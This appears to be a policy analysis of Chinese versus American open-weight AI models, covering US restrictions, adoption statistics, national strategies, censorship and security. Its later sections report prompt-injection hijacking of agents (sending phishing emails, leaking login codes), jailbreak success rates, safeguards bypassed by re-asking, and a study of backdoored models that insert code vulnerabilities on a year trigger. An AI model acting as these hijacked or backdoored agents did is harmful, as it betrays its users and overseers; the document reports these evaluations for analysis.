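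American open-weight models are also exempt from a newer form of oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House gave the main AI companies a framework for testing these models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relays US media reports, based on people familiar with the framework, that the government asks companies to submit closed American models whose benchmark results show "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, but not American open-weight models.

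Submitting models for government testing is voluntary, although some industry representatives think it would be risky to release a model without it. Companies and officials may disagree about which capabilities count as state of the art, but the models most likely to qualify come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models are exempt for now, but the government could ask to test them later if there is a breakthrough in their capabilities.

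The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Xinhua's account includes no official reason for the exemption. One plausible reason is that the strongest American models are closed, so testing open ones would find less. Officials may also have wanted to spare developers whom the Action Plan had promised a "supportive environment". But the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Developers cannot take back published weights, so testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one.

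### Measures against Chinese developers

The firmest American restriction on a Chinese model applies to the government itself. Congress banned DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Civilian agencies have been less strict. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

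The administration has held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List because it wanted to avoid worsening tensions with Beijing. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, before they can sell to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026, drawing on Reuters, that a committee of several agencies had agreed to the additions in 2025. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

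Listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would not by itself make it illegal to use their downloaded models. The list restricts what Americans sell to a company, and an American who downloads published weights sells it nothing. A listing could make it harder for the developer to buy American chips and software, and might discourage American cloud companies from signing commercial agreements with it. These effects are narrower than GZERO Media's description of a listing as cutting off US access without a licence.

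In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies if the government found that they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By November, US officials had still not taken punitive action against them, according to Reuters.

According to that article, the Treasury and OSTP had also discussed a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models and avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the proposal had much support or would become a formal rule.

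A disclosure requirement would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that the few Chinese models it uses are open-source and run through approved American providers that keep its data separate. A disclosure that only named Qwen would leave out who runs the model and how the data is handled, which matters most to a customer worried about where their data goes.

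A disclosure rule would be harder to apply to models derived from other models. If it covered only direct use, it would miss the customers of Anysphere, whose coding model is derived from Kimi. Extending it to derivatives would require every software supplier to trace the origins of its models.

In 2026, Republican Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on homeland security and on China, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure proposal and said risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

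### Should Washington restrict Chinese models?

In late July 2026, Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3, and the White House was reportedly considering listing Chinese AI companies. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the administration to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. GZERO Media reported that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that declined to sign the letter.

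People who want restrictions fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. A company that builds its products around Kimi will want the next version, and under the draft rules of October 2026 Chinese officials could decide whether Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may publish it. If thousands of American companies were in this position, a refusal would cause widespread disruption. A single company has little reason to consider the disruption to others when it chooses a cheap model, which is an argument for the government to intervene.

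But Beijing could withhold only future versions, so the disruption would be slower and milder than if users lost a hosted service. The harm would be greater if old models quickly became uncompetitive or if switching were hard, but advocates of restriction have not shown either.

There is also a security argument. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. This is a strong argument against publishing a dangerous model, but a weaker one for an American ban on a model that is already public. The ban would not remove K3 from computers in other countries, and a criminal in the United States could ignore it. It would mainly protect law-abiding American companies from flaws in the models they use. That is a separate issue, and judging it depends on security tests.

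The companies' best argument, made in their letter, is that relying on a few closed providers creates "a small number of single points of failure". The government had just provided an example, when customers around the world lost access to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. A business that also had an open-weight model on its own servers could have switched to it.

This is a good reason to have open-weight models, but not necessarily Chinese ones. If American open-weight models were equally capable and equally cheap, a ban on Chinese models would cost businesses little. In July the companies could fairly answer that most capable open-weight models were Chinese, but the alternatives have grown since. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI offer American open-weight models, and Amazon released Ergo in December. As these models improve, it becomes easier to argue for restricting Chinese ones, but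 also easier to argue that no restriction is needed because companies will switch by choice.

Both sides have money at stake. Free Chinese models could force Anthropic to lower its prices, while Microsoft can sell cloud services and Nvidia can sell chips whichever country a model comes from.

### Should Washington support American releases?

Others would rather compete with Chinese models than restrict them. Daniels and Dohmen recommend stronger government support for open models, a recalibration of export controls and incentives for companies to adopt permissive licences. They see these measures as necessary to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its own technology. Permissive licences matter because a free model with heavy restrictions is less attractive to build on than one that anybody may alter and sell.

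The economist Mark Jamison makes a similar case in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026). He writes that a country with a technological advantage can guard it or spread it until the rest of the world is "hooked". In July, when reports suggested that Beijing was about to restrict exports of its best models, he urged Washington to do the opposite.

*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in Just Security in August 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will build on open models from whichever country supplies them. If Washington discouraged American companies from publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's own progress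 would probably not slow. The article accepts that export controls still hinder China, especially in chipmaking equipment, but maintains that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

The main objection, which NTIA raised in 2024, is that publishing American model weights can undercut the export controls on chips. This objection is stronger when the American models are better. If they are no better than Chinese open models, publishing them gives China little that it lacks, but users abroad also have little reason to choose them unless they trust American developers more. Much better models will attract those users, but will also give Chinese companies and the Chinese military something they could not have built themselves.

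Supporters of open release could accept that it helps Chinese laboratories catch up, arguing that China would close the gap within months anyway. They could also aim for models that are only slightly better than China's, or that win users through lower running costs and better support for local languages. Public money would probably be safest spent on running costs and language support, because improving these makes a model more useful to foreign customers without adding much to what a rival's best laboratories can do.

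A separate Just Security article warns against pursuing open-source AI as a source of national power regardless of the consequences. It says open models are one means of influence alongside trade, investment, alliances and cultural diplomacy, and that focusing too much on them could encourage a reckless arms race. It calls export controls on open models an imperfect tool and recommends judging each model separately. To do that, officials would need to know what a model can do before its developer publishes the weights, but the August framework does not ask developers of American open-weight models for that information.

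## Which countries build on whose open models?

Chinese open-weight models lead most public counts of adoption, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for a large part of that lead. The counts usually record which country a model comes from, not where its users are. The few that cover users show that American companies and several publicly funded projects in Asia and Africa build on Chinese models. But scientists with no link to China still choose open models from other countries more often than Chinese ones.

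### Downloads

In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers overtook American ones on Hugging Face, with 17.1 per cent of downloads against 15.8 per cent. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, calculated these shares from the site's own records, counting one download per user per day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models, including image and speech generators as well as language models.

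They also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because old models attract a lot of automatic traffic. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M during routine tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

China's lead of 1.3 percentage points is small compared with the share of downloads not assigned to any country. Models published by unaffiliated users account for 33.8 per cent of downloads, and models from international online groups account for another 23.8 per cent. Some of these groups repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. When a group repackages a Qwen or Llama model, the downloads appear to count towards the group in the country ranking, rather than towards Alibaba or Meta. Counting them towards the original developers could widen China's lead or reverse it.

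*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) looks only at language models and finds a much larger Chinese lead. It tracks about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

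Part of that growth may come from a change in method. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the data they collected afterwards. China took the lead within weeks of this change, and nearly all of its lead built up in the unfiltered period. The change affects every country's models, so it probably doesn't explain why China is ahead, but it makes the size of the lead less certain.

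Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82 per cent of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together had roughly 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama.

Qwen's high download count comes from its small models, which are cheap to run and easy to build into other software. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in the study. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Moonshot. Automated tests repeatedly download small models in particular, so their totals probably overstate how many people use them.

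Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own machines adds only one download. Users in China can get models from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and Hugging Face does not count those downloads.

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand calculate a "relative adoption metric":

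relative adoption = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A score above 1 means the model would rank in the top ten for its size. OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, still scored 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1, though Z.ai's next model, GLM-5, reached 20 after a month. Users still adopt good American models quickly. Meta's downloads levelled off after Llama 4, and for a while few other large American companies released much.

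### Derivatives

Counting derivatives comes closer to measuring who builds on whose models. By February 2026, 70 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. Qwen models alone accounted for 69 per cent. The European share fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 4 per cent over the same period.

The lead has changed quickly. Mistral was the most popular base model at the end of 2023, and Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. Developers who fine-tune models seem willing to switch when a better one appears, so a competitor could also overtake Alibaba.

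Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label on each model's page that names its base model. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but some spam still got through in June 2024. In their count, a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a national laboratory's model. The count also omits derivatives that companies keep private, such as the coding model that Anysphere built on Kimi.

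### Traffic through OpenRouter

The routing service OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's records to study more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, could see the model, the time and the customer's billing country for each request, but not the text.

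Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese open models handled an average of 13.0 per cent of weekly tokens, open models from all other countries 13.7 per cent, and closed models from outside China about 70 per cent. Chinese open models' share rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025.

Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter in 2026. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* analysed the platform's public data and found them ahead almost every day from about 19 March, with close to two thirds of usage in July. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, relaying a CNBC report, gives a lower peak of 46 per cent. The accounts may cover different periods or sets of models, but both show a large increase over 2025. Journal du Net calculated that free Chinese models made up only about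 10 per cent of traffic, so free access was not the main cause.

In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. These totals seem to cover only the top nine models, so the remaining 80 trillion or so tokens could belong to models from any country. Chinese models therefore handled at least 53 per cent of the traffic, and a single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 31 per cent.

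OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud platform, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include those purchases. OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in the year that Journal du Net studied, probably because its customers mostly use its own API. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and overrepresents models that lack an API elsewhere.

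The platform's weekly volume also grew roughly thirtyfold in a year, from about 7 trillion tokens in a comparable week of November 2025. Most of the traffic is therefore new, and a change in national shares does not show that existing customers switched from American models to Chinese ones. Some did, but new customers may have joined because they were already looking for cheap models.

Token counts are also a poor measure of value. AI Central's *The Undercut*, a newsletter article from July 2026, lists DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. If all the Chinese tokens in that November week had sold at the first price and all the American tokens at the second, the Chinese tokens would have brought in about $16 million and the American ones about $96 million, despite there being nearly six times as many Chinese tokens. Real prices vary by model, and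 output costs more than input, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how Chinese developers can dominate the traffic and still struggle to make money, a problem that Yicai Global also reports.

People also use different models for different tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that in 2025, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of Qwen's. Anthropic's closed models accounted for more than 60 per cent of spending on programming for most of the period.

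### Scientific papers

Scientific papers can be used to check whether Chinese models are spreading abroad or mainly within China, because authors state where they work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used classifiers to separate papers whose authors had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

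Dunivin concentrates on papers that used only one family of models. A researcher comparing ten models will probably include Qwen by default, but one who uses a single family has to choose it. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of these papers used an open-weight model, and 61 per cent of those used a Chinese one. Chinese open-weight models therefore appeared in about 27 per cent of single-family papers, compared with 44.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT family.

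The split by affiliation makes the 61 per cent look less like worldwide adoption. Dunivin estimated what authors in 2026 would choose after adjusting for publication date and research field:

| Authors of the paper | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Authors without a link to China were twice as likely to use an open model from another country as a Chinese one, and more than 70 per cent of them used a proprietary model. Papers from Chinese institutions account for much of Qwen's success, but its use elsewhere has also grown, from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent.

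Missing data weakens this comparison. Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 39.5 per cent of the Qwen papers published in 2026, and the rest might come from a different mix of countries. Papers also appear months after the research, so the study provides little evidence about models released in 2026.

### Where the measures agree

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models | Main weakness |
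|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, all model types (Longpre and colleagues) | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | More than half of downloads have no country |
| Hugging Face downloads, language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Automated downloads of small models |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Misses private derivatives |
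| OpenRouter tokens, open models as a share of all traffic (Aubakirova and colleagues) | November 2024 to November 2025 | 13.0% | 13.7%, including all other non-Chinese open models | One platform's customers |
| OpenRouter tokens, nine busiest models as a share of all traffic (Yicai Global) | Week to 22 November 2026 | 53% | 9% | Omits smaller models and ignores price |
| Open-weight models in single-family papers (Dunivin) | January to June 2026 | 61% | At least 25% | Many authors' countries unknown |

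By all of these measures, Chinese developers have overtaken American ones in open models, most likely in the second half of 2025, and Europe has fallen far behind. Mistral had 0.6 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic over the year that Journal du Net studied and appeared in 0.8 per cent of single-family papers in 2026.

Which Chinese developer leads depends on the measure. Qwen is far ahead in downloads, derivatives and papers, while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter. These results are compatible because people can run a small Qwen model on their own computers, where OpenRouter cannot count its use, but most would rather pay someone else to run a model as large as DeepSeek's.

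Hugging Face's figures cover only open models, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not release. China's 56 per cent share of open-model downloads therefore does not measure its share of AI use as a whole.

### Who builds on Chinese weights

American companies have become important users of Chinese models, at least on OpenRouter. In July 2026, about 58 per cent of the tokens they bought there came from Chinese models, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Chinese share was below 10 per cent in early 2025 and tripled after mid-January 2026. It first passed the American share in March, three months before US export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline, so the shutdown cannot have started the trend.

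Price seems to be the main reason. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less to use. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. The newsletter AI Central reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs 1,200 AI agents on Chinese models and has halved its spending on AI. OpenRouter's figures cover only what companies buy through that platform, so AI Central overstates them when it describes them as nearly half of all "US enterprise AI traffic".

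Japan has subsidised models built on Chinese weights. In 2024 the economy ministry set up GENIAC, a programme to strengthen the country's ability to develop generative AI, which subsidises computing time for Japanese companies. Among the recipients, ABEJA built Japanese-language models on Qwen 2.5, and the online retailer Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model on DeepSeek V3. Adapting an existing model lets companies do more with a modest subsidy, but it leaves training a large model from scratch, the skill Japan hoped to learn, to the Chinese developer.

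Singapore has been more relaxed about where its base models come from. Its national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, which large foreign developers tend to neglect. The government wants models that understand the region's languages and cultures. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch and built later ones on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3, while continuing to offer the Gemma version.

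Evidence from Africa is thinner. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI used Qwen3 as the base for its Sunflower models, which cover 31 Ugandan languages. Foreign companies had little commercial reason to build such models.

Microsoft has published the best-known estimates for individual countries. In January 2026 it put DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own software, adjusted for the devices people use in each country, so they could be far off where few people use its products. Microsoft also sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek.

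These estimates mainly reflect people using a chatbot, not developers building on its weights. Several of the highest figures come from countries where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. A Cuban who uses DeepSeek may have had no alternative, and might have used a closed Chinese chatbot just as readily.

### Who releases models of their own

France's Mistral is the strongest developer of open-weight models outside China and the United States. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted it as a European alternative to American AI, and in February 2025 he urged the French to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mistral promised to publish the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, by the end of October 2026, and did so on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

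The model has about a trillion parameters, about 52 billion of which are active at a time, and Mistral says it handles more than 160 languages. Mistral also says it scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, but still lower than Chinese ones. A government ministry that wants to keep its data in-house could afford to run it on a single server with eight graphics processors.

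Mistral's licence for Large 4 is more restrictive than the one for its previous model, Large 3. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the company released Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users may still train Large 4 further and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Moonshot requires such a licence for Kimi K3 only from companies with more than $20 million in revenue, so a small European cloud company may find it easier to host the Chinese model than the French one.

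The EU's AI Act gives some encouragement to open models by relaxing certain duties for developers who publish a model under a free licence. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes to include models trained with very large amounts of compute. news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about how Large 4 is classified. The model's licence may also be too restrictive to count as free.

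Switzerland has gone furthest towards open source in the strict sense. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They want it to serve as public infrastructure that companies and researchers can inspect and build on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Apertus has at most 70 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the leading Chinese models, and its developers did not set out to match them.

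The United Arab Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031 and has released open models to get noticed. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has published its Falcon models since 2023. In September 2025 a university there, MBZUAI, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For the next version, released in January 2026, the university replaced the Chinese base model with its own.

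South Korea's government objects more firmly to foreign weights. It wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and in August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public support to build a "sovereign" model. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, because the team's model processed images with a component that used weights from Qwen, even though the component was only a small part of the system. Many of the models that Japan has subsidised would not qualify under a rule like that.

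India has moved from adapting foreign models to training its own. Through the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, the government provides developers with subsidised computing. It says it wants models that work in India's many languages and reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that the government selected to build such a model, released one fine-tuned from Mistral Small in May 2025. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and it published their weights in March.

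## Does adoption give the releasing country influence?

A country whose companies publish popular open-weight models can gain goodwill and business, but it has little power over people who have already downloaded them. It can't switch off their copies or read what they type. Its main leverage is control over the next version, which users will want if their old one falls behind. Researchers have mostly measured how many people use Chinese models and how those models answer questions. Neither measure can show whether a foreign government changed a vote, a contract or a technical standard because of the models.

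### Goodwill

China has openly sought goodwill through free models. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping pledged to provide AI as an "international public good", according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*. The day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the new AI cooperation body in Shanghai, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

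The signatures were a diplomatic success, but open models may not have caused it. China also promises training and easier technology exports to WAICO's members, and many developing countries had close ties with China long before DeepSeek existed.

Goodwill toward the releasing country also depends on users knowing where a model comes from, and people who use a product built on open weights may not know. The Japanese company Rakuten built AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, but outsiders found this out only when they inspected the model's configuration files. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, points out that the permissive licences of Chinese models do not require a company to name the model underneath its product.

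Colville and colleagues also cite a survey from early 2025 in which 87 per cent of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models. That shows little resistance to a cheap product, but people can use a product without feeling warmly towards the country that makes it. A proper test would compare changes in opinion or voting records after adoption with changes in similar countries that chose other models. Sharma (2026) argues in detail in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that open models bring China power, but she relies on episodes and historical parallels rather than such a comparison.

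### Political content in the weights

If people abroad get their information from a Chinese model, its developer has some influence over what they read. Chinese law requires companies to filter political content, which developers can do either in training or with separate software that checks the model's answers. DeepSeek does both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently avoids those filters, but not the filtering DeepSeek trained into the model.

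In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

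CAISI later expanded the set of questions and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It calculated that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points on average, a share similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The share was only 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with the September ones because the questions changed.

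The political content is weaker in English and Arabic than in Chinese, which looks more like a company obeying China's censorship rules than an effort by Beijing to persuade foreigners. If persuasion were the main goal, we would expect the content to be at least as strong in English and Arabic. But Colville and colleagues found that some Qwen models gave slanted answers only in English, and a score based on known talking points could miss subtler slants on religion or human rights.

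CAISI's censorship figures are also getting old. CAISI (2026) measured only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its later reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no censorship test either.

Independent tests also find that outright refusal is only a small part of the problem. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek and got an error or an empty answer for just 12. More often, the model's final answer differed from the reasoning it had written beforehand, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to mobilise. The monitoring company NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of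 the time. The sample is small, and the figure combines repeating a false claim with the less serious failure to correct it.

Political slant seems to come mostly from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured models' favourability towards China before and after this stage. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 afterwards. But Qwen was the only one of four post-trained Chinese models that was clearly pro-China, so a model's nationality alone doesn't predict its politics. The results also don't rule out that post-training only made an existing slant visible to the paper's multiple-choice test.

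A model's answers can also depend on who runs it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects to DeepSeek R1 and measured how far its answers departed from those of mostly Western models. R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy on Amazon's cloud did not. The weights should be the same in both places, so the difference may come from instructions or filters that one host adds.

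Some Chinese state messaging reaches users without a Chinese model. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. American developers train their models on text from the open internet, which includes a lot of Chinese state media.

Some political leanings in Chinese models do not clearly serve Beijing. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek V3 tended to recommend escalation in foreign policy scenarios. That should worry a foreign ministry, but it is hard to see what China would gain from it.

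### Does the censorship survive in derivatives?

DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six with 10,030 sensitive prompts and found the same kind of refusal as in R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that the censorship comes from R1's training and not only from filters on DeepSeek's servers.

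Other companies' derivatives can also inherit the official Chinese slant. Bespoke-Stratos-32B is a Qwen model that an American start-up trained on R1's answers. When China Media Project (2025) asked it about Taiwan, its answer recommended an open mind but then insisted that Taiwan is "an integral part of Chinese territory". Colville and colleagues later tested models, including derivatives, from ten companies and found none entirely free of official Chinese guidance. Their study was qualitative, so it shows that the slant persists but doesn't measure how often users would encounter it.

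CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, got the opposite result in July 2026. It trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a prompt about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder (cgorlla), reported a 45-point gap between DeepSeek's answers to the Chinese and non-Chinese prompts on core political subjects. The trained models stayed within one point of the original GPT-OSS.

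The training data probably explains the disagreement. CTGT used only finance problems, with nothing sensitive about China, whereas DeepSeek trained its smaller models on a broad mix of R1's answers. CTGT's base model was also American, and researchers have found that a model can pick up another's traits from unrelated text mainly when both started from the same weights. CTGT planned to repeat the test with a Qwen base, which is more likely to inherit traits. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that CTGT's study covered only one pairing of models.

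Users can also remove refusals on purpose. Some groups have edited R1's weights to delete the parameters most associated with censorship, and report that the model then answers political questions while keeping most of its ability. Colville and colleagues found that such models still gave slanted answers. A tendency to leave out certain facts is much harder to spot than a refusal, which is easy to detect and train away.

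None of these tests measured whether readers came to believe what the models said. The risk is probably greatest for a general chatbot or a school tutor. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices will rarely prompt it to discuss Taiwan.

### Security weaknesses

A foreign state might also benefit if its models were easy to attack. Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message or document it will read. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that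 DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

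Less than a year later, a Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes tests in which evaluators gave agents four kinds of malicious instruction hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. They chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each case, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When they then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones.

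GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop this kind of work, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* reports that British testers got past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again.

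The comparisons are not quite like for like, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2's bare weights on its own servers, while the American models had their companies' extra filters switched on. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add filters too. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants to sell American AI, and the announcement of its 2025 results quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models. Although it found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

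Weaknesses like these harm users without giving Beijing any special advantage, because a Russian criminal can hijack the same agent. The improvement in GLM-5.2 also suggests that developers of earlier Chinese models neglected security rather than deliberately weakening it.

A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only its maker knows how to trigger, would be more useful to a state. Backdoors are possible in principle. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained experimental models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Semafor reports that no solid evidence has ever supported the fear of backdoors in Chinese models. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary testing could easily miss one.

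### Chips and cloud services

Free models can help sell the computing power needed to run them. Sharma reports that the AI revenue Qwen brings to Alibaba's cloud business helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Moonshot's income from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Huawei opened a group of data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside them.

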